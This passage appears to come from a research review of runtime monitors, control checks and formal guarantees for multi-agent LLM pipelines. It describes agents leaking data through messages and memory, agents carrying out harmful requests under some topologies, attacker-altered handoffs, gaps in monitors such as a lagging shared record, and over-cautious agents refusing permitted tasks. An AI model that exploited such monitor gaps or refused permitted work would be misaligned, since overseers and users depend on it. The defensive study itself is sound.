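However, the ratings are unreliable even for a single agent. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statement and the scale, so a consistent agent would have given the same score. Most models' scores on using harmful means for good ends shifted a lot, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other. A company should therefore not give much weight to a small difference between a group and a single agent on such questions.

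A shift of this kind matters most for general norms, which code can hardly check. Agents that discuss whether to mislead one supplier so that twenty others get paid on time might reach a conclusion that none of them would have reached alone. The approval rule is less vulnerable, because checking the record gives the same result whatever the agents have concluded.

### Norms that nobody programmed

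Groups of agents can also settle on shared habits. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five turns. The agents had no information that they belonged to a larger group, and no incentive to make the whole group agree.

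With three of the four models, all 24 agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

The groups favoured some letters over others, even when single agents did not. In one test with two letters, M and Q, agents showed no significant preference without any history, but they did by their third turn. After one pair of failed turns, agents picked M 84.8% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, they picked Q only 45.1% of the time. The bias was in how the model responded to a history, so it could be found by testing one agent with the right history, but not by testing the model's first choice. Baumann and Starnini's questions similarly revealed how agents respond to their contacts.

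Which letter a group adopts hardly matters, but other habits could. Payments agents might come to read "reviewed" in a shared file as "approved", because batches with that label tend to go through. No study here has observed such a norm in a working pipeline. The norm could form only if agents kept a memory between runs or had a shared store of notes, and many pipelines start each run afresh.

### Does topology determine safety?

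Bajaj and colleagues conclude from their loan experiments that in systems of agents "safety is determined by interaction topology, not model weights". They use "topology" broadly, to include the order of the agents and the way their answers are combined. If they were right, choosing a better model would do little to make a company's pipeline safer.

Their own results do not support this. Besides the sequences, they tested a parallel arrangement, in which the four agents judged separately and a fifth combined their answers. Average approval rates were:

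| Model | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.1% | 81.7% |

Switching from a sequential to a parallel arrangement raised the small model's approval rate by 16.9 points and lowered the large model's by 1.4. Within the parallel arrangement, replacing the small model with the large one changed the rate by 16.6 points, about as much as the largest effect of changing the arrangement. The small model approved about 95% of applicants with low credit scores when it worked in parallel, which makes its review almost worthless. The large model approved 75% of them and 90% of applicants with high scores. Bajaj and colleagues held the agents' instructions fixed and did not vary their safety training, so the experiments cannot show that alignment is unimportant.

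They also argue that larger models make cascades worse. Their evidence is that agents using the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier error, compared with roughly 90% agreement with the small model. But capable agents may agree because they read the same application in the same way. Identifying a cascade would require knowing how often the agents agree when they work separately. The effect of order, a more direct sign of influence, was much smaller in the larger models.

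Hashemi and colleagues compared models' choices with those they made independently, the baseline this argument requires, and found the opposite trend. Models with higher scores on a general index of capability herded less. Models without extended reasoning moved 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did. GPT-5 moved about as far as people with ranked lists did, and Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far. All 13 models still herded to some extent, and newer models are now in use.

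In studies of harmful requests, results also depend heavily on the model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), GPT-5.4 carried out at most 3% of these requests in any topology, while the riskiest topology was a star for one weaker model and a mesh for another. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for such tests, reports that safety training was the strongest predictor of how a model behaved by itself, although putting a Qwen model in a star raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from 17% to 36%. In MasDrift, reserved actions likewise became more common in deeper hierarchies but stayed rare when every agent ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

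The same change in topology can have opposite effects on different tasks, so its effect cannot always be predicted from topology alone. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, three of four posts spread more easily when agents had five contacts on average than when they had two. The fourth, about gun rights, spread more easily with two. To reach half the network, it needed about 3% of agents to share it at the start when agents averaged two contacts, and about 6% when they averaged five. Agents were often willing to share this post after seeing a single contact do so, which helps most where agents have few contacts.

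The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that topology can change what a group of agents does, but the size and direction of the change depend on the model and the task. If a payments company reorders its reviewers or replaces the model, the system needs new tests.

### Hidden orchestrators and the "risk horizon"

Some researchers suspect that interaction between agents can harm a system in ways its output does not reveal. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. In one task, the agents played people living together while an automated system made increasingly coercive demands on them. In the other, they reviewed a software specification with three planted errors.

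Among groups of agents given lengthy ethical instructions, those with a hidden orchestrator scored about one standard deviation higher on a "dissociation index" than those with a visible leader. Yet every group found at least one planted error. Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration distorts agents' internal states and that tests of their output miss the distortion.

The index is much narrower than its name suggests. It rises with the share of an agent's actions that are private notes and with the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. Private notes made up 43.7% of the hidden orchestrator's actions and 11.2% of its workers', a comparison Fukui had not planned in advance. But according to its prompt, members did not know the orchestrator existed and could not directly see its statements, so it had an ordinary reason to write fewer public messages.

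The perfect score on the specification is also weak evidence. Fukui counted errors by searching for keywords, and the same search found matches in all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted errors. The study shows that hiding an orchestrator changed how much the agents wrote in private and which words they used. It does not show disturbed agents producing good work, because the two measures come from different tasks. It is still a hypothesis that hiding an orchestrator makes a pipeline less safe.

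Bisconti and colleagues propose a more general idea, the "Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon". This is a boundary beyond which a group of agents becomes unstable even though each one remains aligned. They suggest that its position depends on who can influence whom, how hard the agents' reasoning is to follow, and how far their goals have drifted apart. They also suggest measuring, for example, how long an error takes to reach half the agents and what share of agents adopt a risky behaviour.

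Bisconti and colleagues call their framework conceptual and preliminary, and leave experiments to later work. Abrupt changes do occur in simulations. In the naming game, a minority that always used a different letter could convert the whole group once it was large enough. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, a small increase in the number of agents who shared a post at the start could make it suddenly spread widely. But these tipping points varied with the letter, the post, the network and the model. A company could measure how fast errors spread in its own traces, but Bisconti and colleagues give no value at which a pipeline would cross the horizon.

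## Checks on messages and actions while the system runs

A company can stop a bad payment without knowing why its agents went wrong, because software outside the agents can inspect the payment tool call before it runs. A handoff may have dropped the approval rule, or the agents may have persuaded one another to accept a duplicate invoice, but both errors lead to the same tool call. If every consequential action needs this software's approval, the software is called a reference monitor.

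Checks can act at four points in a run:

| Where the check acts | What it can catch in the payments pipeline | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | An account number on its way to the screening agent | An agent that ignores a correct handoff |
| Proposed action | A payment to an account outside the supplier register | Whether earlier steps make the payment improper |
| Path so far | A payment without an earlier approval | Anything that the record leaves out |
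| Final result | A finished batch that breaks a listed requirement | Harm done along the way |

Comparing each call with the user's original request, as one of the MasDrift defences did, is a check on the proposed action.

Leaks show why the position of a check matters. Li and colleagues replayed the 4,979 AgentLeak runs with two filters, and measured the share of runs in which forbidden data leaked:

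| Filter | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final output only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Output, messages and memory | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

A company that looked only at the final output would think the first filter had nearly solved the problem. The replay can't show whether the agents would still have finished their work with parts of their messages removed. On runs held back for testing, the strictest filter leaked nothing but also removed everything the final answer was allowed to contain. Filters that treated each field separately kept all the permitted information and leaked in 1.7% of runs.

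### Policies over paths

Kaptein and colleagues describe a check on the path as a function. Before an agent takes a step, the monitor computes for each policy *j*

πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1].

Here A is the agent, P the steps it has completed, s* the step it proposes, and Σ a record that all the agents share. The function returns the probability that the step would violate the policy, though for most company rules it only has to return 0 or 1. It has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the result.

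The monthly limit can be written in this form. Let T(k) be the total already paid to supplier *k* this month. Then

π(A, P, s*, Σ) = 1 if s* pays *x* dollars to supplier *k*, T(k) + x > 50,000, and fewer than two people have signed,

and π = 0 otherwise. The amount and the supplier come from s*, and T(k) comes from Σ. The signatures have to be in Σ too, because the manager answers the orchestrator and the payments agent's own path may contain no approval at all.

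When the two payments agents each try to pay 30,000 dollars, the first payment scores 0. The second brings the total to 60,000 and scores 1, so the monitor holds it until a second person signs. This works only if T(k) is updated before the monitor evaluates the second payment. In Kyvvu, a commercial monitor that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the shared record can lag slightly behind events, and they acknowledge that the monitor may miss violations when many agents act at once. For a spending limit, the monitor should reserve the amount as soon as it approves a payment and release it if the payment fails.

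A prompt that states the limit is not a policy in this sense, because it makes violations less likely but evaluates nothing. Ordinary access control does count as a policy, though a very limited one:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) = 0 if A may take actions of this type, and 1 otherwise.

This ignores the path, the amount and the ledger, so every payment scores 0 once the agent has permission to use the release tool.

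When several policies apply, the monitor combines their scores as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

The monitor then lets the step through, blocks it and ends the task, or pauses to give the agent a hint or consult a person, depending on thresholds that the company sets. The combined score can mislead because ten policies that each return 0.1 give a v of 0.65, so the monitor might block a step that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues also concede that nobody has enough labelled runs to test whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. Rules that return only 0 or 1, like the payment rules, avoid both problems.

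### Following influence from one agent to another

FORGE, a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keeps a graph of events in place of separate paths. An arrow links one event to another that it may have influenced, because the same agent produced both, because an agent received a message before acting, or because a tool returned a result that an agent then used. The policies are rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In the payments case, one rule could be:

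Deny(a) :- Payment(a), not HasApproval(a).

The rule blocks action *a* if *a* is a payment and the monitor cannot establish that it has an approval. Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false. This is safe here because a lost approval only delays the payment. It is dangerous for a rule such as "deny if the supplier has a new owner", because the payment goes ahead if that fact never reaches the monitor. A safer rule would deny payment unless the record contains a sanctions search made after the latest check of the supplier's ownership.

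Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so FORGE can follow influence through any number of handoffs. If the orchestrator's message depends on a list that contains account numbers, the monitor can label the message as sensitive, and then label whatever depends on the message. A simple rule of this kind would also stop the orchestrator from sending the screening agent the names alone, because they came from the same list as the account numbers. The company could avoid this by having trusted code extract the names and remove the label.

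FORGE's guarantees depend on it intercepting every relevant action, recording influence correctly and having a policy that reflects what the user intended. *ActGov* (2026) is more compact. Before allowing or denying a call, it reduces the history to a fixed set of records, one of which lists pending obligations.

### Keeping constraints in the system's state

A monitor can be in place and still apply an outdated rule, or leave no evidence of why it allowed a payment. Li and colleagues propose "Constraint State Governance" to prevent both. It has four steps:

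1. **Signed rule.** Software turns each rule into a token that contains a hash of its wording, a condition that code can check, its scope, its priority, an expiry time and a version number. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The software signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. **Current state.** The system keeps a state, Bₜ, which contains the active rules, the agents' roles, remaining budgets, labels on sensitive data and any permissions that someone has revoked. It joins this state to the latest value of the audit record, rₜ, and signs the hash of the two, Dₜ = H(Bₜ ‖ rₜ). Agents receive this signed digest.
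3. **Admission test.** An agent that wants to take a critical action submits its digest, its permission and its evidence. The system works out what the action would do. It allows the action only if the digest is current, the permission covers the effects, the data may go where the action would send it, the evidence is sufficient and every active rule's condition holds.
4. **Audit record.** Whether it allows or blocks the action, the system records an event, eₜ, with the agent, the decision, the reason and hashes of what the agent submitted. It then computes rₜ₊₁ = H(rₜ ‖ H(eₜ)). Changing an old entry would change every later value.

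In the payments case, the payments agent would have to submit the manager's approval as evidence.

The digest could also prevent the two 30,000-dollar payments. Each recorded event changes rₜ, and therefore Dₜ, so the second agent's digest would be out of date after the first payment. The agent would then have to fetch the current state, which would show the new total if the system had updated it. But agents working in parallel would keep making one another's digests out of date.

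Li and colleagues guarantee that any critical action that takes effect has passed the admission test under the current state, and that nobody can change its record undetected once someone has announced the latest audit value. The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash, that every critical action goes through the test, and that each rule's condition correctly evaluates the action's effects. The cryptographic assumptions are standard, but a company has to establish the others for its own tools. When the effects are uncertain, the system should try the action in isolation or refer it to a person. The AgentLeak replay tested only the parts that control information and keep the audit record, so there is no comparable evidence for the rest.

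### Duties that remain after an action

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) applies a policy language called Rei to AI agents. Rei is based on deontic logic, the logic of permission and duty. Besides permissions and prohibitions, it has obligations, which can arise from a permitted action, such as a duty to report a payment after making it. It also has dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation.

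One example is a payments agent that may not make high-value payments on its own. A credential from the treasury permits such a payment, and an explicit priority rule makes this permission override the prohibition. After making the payment, the agent must file a report with the US financial-crimes authority within 15 days, unless a dispensation removes that duty because the customer is exempt. A company that wanted to let the agent make larger payments alone would have to change the written policy, which would leave a record.

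The software can guarantee that an agent becomes obliged to report, but not that it does so. It sets a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. Joshi and colleagues suggest requiring a signed receipt from the report's intended recipient, though their prototype does not yet verify signatures.

Temporal logic can also track unfinished duties. ContrAgent, a monitor that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. Two rules for the payments agent could be:

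(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

G (pay → F record)

U means "until", G "always" and F "at some later point", while ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The first formula holds if the agent pays nothing until there is an approval, or never pays at all. The monitor can enforce it by blocking the first early payment. The second holds if the agent eventually records every payment in the ledger. An unrecorded payment doesn't break this rule while the session is running, because the agent may yet record it. When the session ends, the monitor reminds the agent of pending duties and counts any that remain as violations, but by then the money has gone. Replacing F with X, for "next", makes the rule stricter, so the monitor rejects any other action until the agent has recorded the payment.

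ContrAgent can also count calls and compare amounts with a limit. Its counters reset each session, so checking the monthly limit would still require a total from the ledger.

Xiao and colleagues tested contracts on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The procedures permitted some tasks and forbade others:

| Control | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
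|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

The prompt made the agent too cautious, especially when there were many rules. The prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more rules. The prompt's effectiveness also depended on the model. With the smaller Flash-Lite, the prompted agent blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while the share blocked under contracts stayed at 98%.

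The test favors contracts because Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the benchmark's own structured rules. A company would first have to translate its written policies into such rules. Even so, when they replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken a procedure, the contracts caught only about 75%. They missed the rest mainly because they did not cover those violations. The tests also used single agents, so they did not measure how well contracts would work across handoffs.

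### Signed lists of requirements

Chen and colleagues tested a check that follows the user's requirements through a pipeline. In the pipeline, an orchestrator reads a request and briefs two workers, and a fourth agent, the merger, combines their proposals into a decision. The 48 invented tasks cover areas such as IT access and finance approval, and each has two mandatory requirements that code can score exactly.

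In the signed version, the orchestrator stores each requirement as a word-for-word quotation from the request and a condition that code can check. For the monthly limit, an entry could pair the company's sentence with the condition "total > 50,000 → signatures ≥ 2". Code discards any entry whose quotation does not appear in the request, then signs the list. It verifies the list on arrival and tests the merger's decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the merger can repair it once. If it fails again, the system makes no decision.

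The researchers compared this with a structured handoff, which listed the requirements in a fixed format but had no check. They counted a decision as unsafe if it broke at least one of the original requirements. With Qwen3-8B, when an attacker altered the handoff or gave an agent false information, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with structured handoffs to 9.0% with signed lists. The design guarantees part of this fall, because a list altered on the way fails the signature check. In 97.9% of those runs, the system stopped.

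Chen and colleagues compared code with a language model at checking the decision itself, giving both the same lists and decisions. The code caught 78.7% of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, and the model caught 59.0%. The code's false-alarm rate was also 43 percentage points lower, although that comparison used only 28 correct decisions. The code could still miss violations because it tested decisions against the orchestrator's list, which was sometimes wrong.

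Without an attacker, the benefit depended on the model:

| Model | Unsafe, structured | Unsafe, signed | Correct, structured | Correct, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 91.7% | 77.8% |

With signed lists, Qwen made many fewer unsafe decisions, but it more often made no decision and did not make more correct ones. The other two models did slightly worse on safety with signed lists, by three runs out of 36 each, and their number of correct decisions fell by more than that. With gpt-oss-20b, the orchestrator failed to produce a usable list in 8 of the 36 tasks.

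The remaining errors arose when the orchestrator first extracted the requirements. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen's pipeline perfect lists, unsafe decisions fell to zero, and correct decisions without an attacker rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. Of 139 entries Qwen had extracted, 54 were preferences it had recorded as mandatory. Checking quotations does not catch this mistake, because every quotation in such an entry can be genuine. A signature also does not help if someone corrupts the request or the list before the software signs it.

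It would make sense for the payments company to have the manager confirm the list once, before any agent acts on it. The approval rule and the monthly limit rarely change, so the company could write those entries by hand and have the orchestrator extract only what is new in each request. Chen and colleagues did not test either arrangement or any flagship models.

### What code cannot check

All these checks need a condition that code can evaluate. "Be careful with this data", an example from Li and colleagues, has no such condition, and neither does a general duty to treat suppliers fairly. Code can check that the agents applied the same payment terms to everyone, but not whether those terms are fair to a supplier in unusual circumstances.

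Proportionality and dignity are even harder to check. Suppose the agents find one invoice that may be a duplicate and withhold everything the company owes that supplier, a small firm that has said it needs the money for wages. They then send the supplier a curt message accusing it of fraud. None of the four payment rules forbids this. A person would probably see that withholding payment on the one invoice was enough and that the message was insulting.

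Code can still make sure that somebody considers the matter. A rule could require a written reason, an end date and the manager's agreement before the agents hold more than one invoice from a supplier. The monitor would check that these exist, and the manager would judge whether the reason is good. Li and colleagues similarly recommend putting constraints in a checkable form only if they decide whether a critical action may go ahead, and leaving the others to written policy and human review. They also accept that rules can conflict, for example when a privacy rule requires deleting data needed for an audit. People have to decide which rule should take priority, though the system can record which one did.

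A second language model can judge fairness or tone, but its verdicts may change from one run to the next. Kaptein and colleagues would treat its judgement as another step in the path. A policy could then require that judgement before a message goes out, even though the judgement remains uncertain.

### When to send a case to a person

Human approval is also a step in the path. A policy has to specify when the monitor requests approval, what the person sees, and which later actions that approval permits. If the manager approves a batch of invoices and the orchestrator then adds another, the monitor should request approval again.

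One possible trigger is uncertainty. In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) had GPT-5 agents review 112 chatbot answers about self-harm under an invented hospital procedure. A worker agent labelled each answer safe, unsafe or uncertain. A triage agent passed doubtful cases to a risk or legal agent, and cases that were still uncertain went to a person. The researchers had each agent answer one, three or five times and followed the majority. The table gives averages over five runs:

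| | Single agent | Team, 1 answer | Team, 3 answers | Team, 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Unsafe answers labelled safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |

The gain in accuracy is smaller than the reported figures suggest. They seem to count every case sent to a person as an error, which penalises the single agent for referring cases. Among the cases that the system decided alone, accuracy was about 82% for the single agent and 88% for the team that answered once. That team also labelled more unsafe answers as safe, although the difference is within the margin of error. The set had only 44 unsafe answers, too few to show that cutting human review was safe.

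Asking an agent the same question several times shows whether its answers are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. If a sanctions search missed the supplier's new owner, the screening agent may clear the supplier five times out of five. A payments company should therefore also consider what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it. The company could have a person review a large first payment to a new account even when every agent is confident, and let the agents resolve a misspelt invoice reference themselves.

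### The cost of false refusals

A monitor could prevent every violation by blocking everything, so Kaptein and colleagues set the goal of completing as much valuable work as possible while keeping expected violations within a limit the organisation chooses. They recommend first running each new policy in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked.

General rules can produce many false refusals. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five rules to recorded runs. Each rule required an approval or similar step before a type of risky action. At least one rule fired in 29.3% of 123 ordinary runs, and in 79.2% of those in banking. The recordings contain no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues consider such rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.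 The payments company would have the same problem if its manager approved batches by telephone and nobody recorded the approval.

A check can refuse many requests but block few correct decisions. Chen and colleagues also tested a check that searched the requirement list, before it was signed, for gaps and for preferences recorded as mandatory. It refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. But of the 22 requests it refused with Qwen, 7 would have led to unsafe decisions and 11 would have produced no decision anyway, so the check prevented only 4 correct decisions. Real requests would probably be harder for the check, because the researchers took some of its word lists from the artificial sentences used in the test.

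A refusal disrupts a task less if the agent can correct its mistake. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it returns the rule and, where possible, the missing step, such as checking the refund policy first. However, Xiao and colleagues found that in the healthcare tasks the agent sometimes did not try again after receiving the message, and completion of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 83%.

Checks can also help agents finish their work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on a call's arguments and the state of a database raised success on a benchmark, because they stopped wrong changes that would have made the task impossible. Similarly, if a monitor blocks a payment to the wrong account, the agent can still look up the right one and pay the supplier that day.

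## Proofs and statistical guarantees for a whole pipeline

A monitor can stop a bad payment when an agent attempts it, but a company may also want to know in advance how the whole pipeline will behave. It could prove that certain runs are impossible, or estimate how often they happen and bound the error in that estimate. Both methods have to infer the system's behavior from facts about single agents, and the system can violate a constraint even if every agent follows its own rules.

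### From one agent's guarantee to the next one's assumption

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). A is what the component may assume about its surroundings, and G is what it guarantees if the assumption holds. An agent M meets the contract if

runs(M) ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where Ā is the set of runs in which the assumption fails. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a refund agent assumes that a policy service gives it valid authorisation data, and guarantees that it will refund only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a wrong limit, the agent has not broken its contract.

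In the payments pipeline, two contracts could be:

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A₁: the list it receives names every supplier in the batch and its current owner | G₁: every supplier and owner has a result from today's sanctions lists |
| Payments | A₂: the record holds such a result for every supplier in the batch | G₂: it pays only suppliers whose result is clear |

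Let H be the condition that the screening results reach the record unchanged. Then:

1. If A₁ holds, the screening agent's contract gives G₁. Together, G₁ and H imply A₂.
2. If A₂ holds, the payments agent's contract gives G₂.

A₁ and H together imply that the pipeline pays only suppliers that passed today's search. Neither agent could guarantee this alone, because the screening agent can't pay anyone and the payments agent can't search the lists.

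The derivation depends on A₁, which still has to be established. If the records agent drops the note about a supplier's new owner, A₁ is false and the conclusion no longer follows, even though both agents have kept their contracts. Xiao and colleagues separate such assumption failures from guarantee violations, so the company can tell whether to repair the agent or the source of its input.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, sets four conditions for joining two agents' contracts:

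- **Compatible formats.** If the screening agent can report "possible match", the payments agent must be able to read that answer.
- **Discharged assumptions.** The first agent's guarantee and the handoff condition must imply the second agent's assumption, as in step 1.
- **Consistent permissions.** The first agent may not be free to do something that the second agent's rules prohibit. A records agent that may put account numbers in any list fails this condition if the screening agent may not handle them.
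- **Safe recovery.** If the first agent corrects a mistake, its corrected output must still satisfy the second agent's assumption.

An agent that pays nobody satisfies G₂, so a useful contract must also state what counts as finishing the job. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines this as a class of acceptable outcomes instead of one correct answer, which can include abstaining for a good reason or escalating to a person. For the payments agent, releasing an approved batch would be acceptable, and so would holding an unapproved one and asking the manager.

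### Contracts for agents that sometimes fail

The derivation assumes that each agent always keeps its contract. But language models obey rules only with some probability, so almost every agent would fail a contract that demanded perfect behaviour. Bhardwaj therefore defines contract satisfaction probabilistically and divides constraints into hard ones, which a single violation breaches, and soft ones, which the agent may break briefly if it recovers.

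Let h(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step *t*, and s(t) the share of soft ones. An agent satisfies its contract with probability *p*, tolerance δ and recovery window *k* if, over a session of fixed length that starts with the contract's preconditions met,

P[h(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p

P[every time s(t) < 1 − δ, s rises to at least 1 − δ again within k steps] ≥ p.

"No payment before approval" would be a hard constraint, and "stay courteous to suppliers" a soft one. With δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break up to a tenth of its soft constraints at any step, and has three steps to recover if it breaks more.

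Bhardwaj illustrates why recovery matters using an example agent that has an independent 99% chance of complying at each step. Its chance of complying at all of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. If a repair attempt follows each violation and succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that any violation goes unrepaired is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5%, so the agent keeps its soft guarantee with probability at least 95%.

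None of this helps with the approval rule, because nobody can repair a payment that has already gone to the wrong firm. An agent that obeyed the rule for 99% of payments would break it at least once in nearly two thirds of runs with 100 payments. In Bhardwaj's tests, seven models kept their hard constraints 88% to 100% of the time, and the lower end of that range would be unacceptable for payments. Where code can check a hard rule, blocking any action that breaks it makes more sense than accepting *p* below 1. Probabilistic contracts are more useful for work that code can't settle, such as deciding whether two entries in the register refer to the same supplier.

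### How reliability adds up over four stages

Suppose that a pipeline has four stages, each of which meets its contract in 90% of runs, and that the run succeeds only if all four do. If the stages fail independently, the chance of success is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656.

Without independence, the individual rates give only a range. The worst case is that the failures never coincide. Each stage then spoils a different 10% of runs, which leaves 60%. In the best case, all four stages fail in the same runs, which leaves 90%. For *m* stages with reliabilities p₁ to pₘ, the general rule is

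max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

| Reliability of each stage | Floor without assumptions | If independent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.656 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |

When each stage is very reliable, assuming that stages fail independently hardly changes the lowest possible reliability of the pipeline. If each stage's reliability is 0.75, that minimum is zero without the assumption, so testing stages individually can't rule out a pipeline that never works.

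In Bhardwaj's formula, the reliability of a chain is the product of the reliabilities of its agents and of the handoffs between them. If four agents and three handoffs are each 0.9 reliable and fail independently, the chain's reliability is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478. Without independence, it could be as low as 0.3.

### When two agents share a model

Bhardwaj's formula assumes that once a handoff is sound, nothing else about the first agent's work affects the second agent's chance of success. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this assumption in 18,000 runs. In each run, one agent worked on a retail or finance task, such as applying a refund policy or screening a name against a watchlist, then handed over to a second agent with its own contract. Ordinary code scored both agents, so any link between their failures could not have come from an AI judge.

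The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model, a smaller one from Mistral or one from Google, for 6,000 missions each. The last column follows from the published counts:

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, where either did | Second failed, where the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 90% | 92% |
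| Smaller model, same vendor | 39% | 51% | 74% | 97% |
| Another vendor's model | 38% | 37% | 79% | 87% |

When the agents ran the same model, at least one failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of these (90.0%). Both failed in 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

This matters most when one agent is there to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose that a writer prepares payment batches and a reviewer checks them, and that each fails on 10% of batches. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of batches. Now suppose that their failures overlap as much as in the same-model missions, and let *x* be the chance that both fail. At least one fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − x, so

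x / (0.2 − x) = 0.9, which gives x = 0.18 / 1.9 ≈ 0.095.

Out of 1,000 batches, the writer would get 100 wrong. The reviewer would miss about 95 of them, although the company expected it to miss 10.

The 9.5% figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The second agent in these missions did the next part of the task instead of reviewing the first part, so it may have failed because it received bad input. Bad input can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller test where the agents never saw one another's work, two copies of the same model still failed together in about 83% of the missions where at least one failed. That would put the joint failure rate at 9.1%.

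The overlap also depends on how often each agent fails. When the first agent ran Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, it failed in only 1.7% of missions. The second agent failed in 5.9%, including all 33 of the missions where the first one did, yet the overlap dropped to 29%. To judge how useful its reviewer is, a company should measure how often it misses the writer's mistakes, because a low overlap can just mean that the reviewer makes many mistakes of its own.

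When every agent has to succeed, a pipeline succeeds more often if its agents tend to fail on the same missions than if they fail independently. Two copies of the same model both succeeded in 59.7% of missions, compared with the 38.1% expected under independence. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain of such agents and overestimates the reliability of a check by a second agent.

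### Does it help to change the vendor?

Before collecting the data, Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that failures would be most closely linked between copies of one model, less so between different models from one vendor, and least between models from different vendors. The prediction about copies of one model held in the main test and in two smaller tests with other arrangements of agents.

It failed for the vendor. The other vendor's model did worse than the smaller Mistral model, with a failure overlap of 79% against 74%. This is partly an artefact, because the smaller model often failed alone, which lowers its overlap. The researchers also used the odds ratio, which does not depend on the failure rates in the same way, and by that measure the difference in the main test was not statistically significant. They chose to lead with the odds ratio after seeing the data, but they report all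 the other measures.

The experiment doesn't show that vendor diversity is useless, because it tried only one model of each kind, all of them small, and a substitute can differ from the original in skill as well as in its blind spots. For the payments company, the more important number may be the 87% in the table, because even with another vendor's model, the second agent failed in most of the missions where the first did. Changing the reviewer's model is worth doing, but a check by ordinary code or a person who looks at the invoice itself would be less likely to share the agents' mistakes.

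### A floor from measured behaviour

Between assuming independence and assuming nothing, a company can measure how often its agents succeed together. Suppose that three agents each succeed in 60% of runs. The floor from these rates alone is zero. Suppose also that each pair succeeds together in 46.5% of runs, and let *r* be the chance that all three succeed. The runs in which agent 1 succeeds along with agent 2, agent 3 or both are all runs in which agent 1 succeeds, so

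0.465 + 0.465 − r ≤ 0.6, which gives r ≥ 0.33.

The pair measurements have raised the floor from zero to 33%, with no assumption about why the agents fail together.

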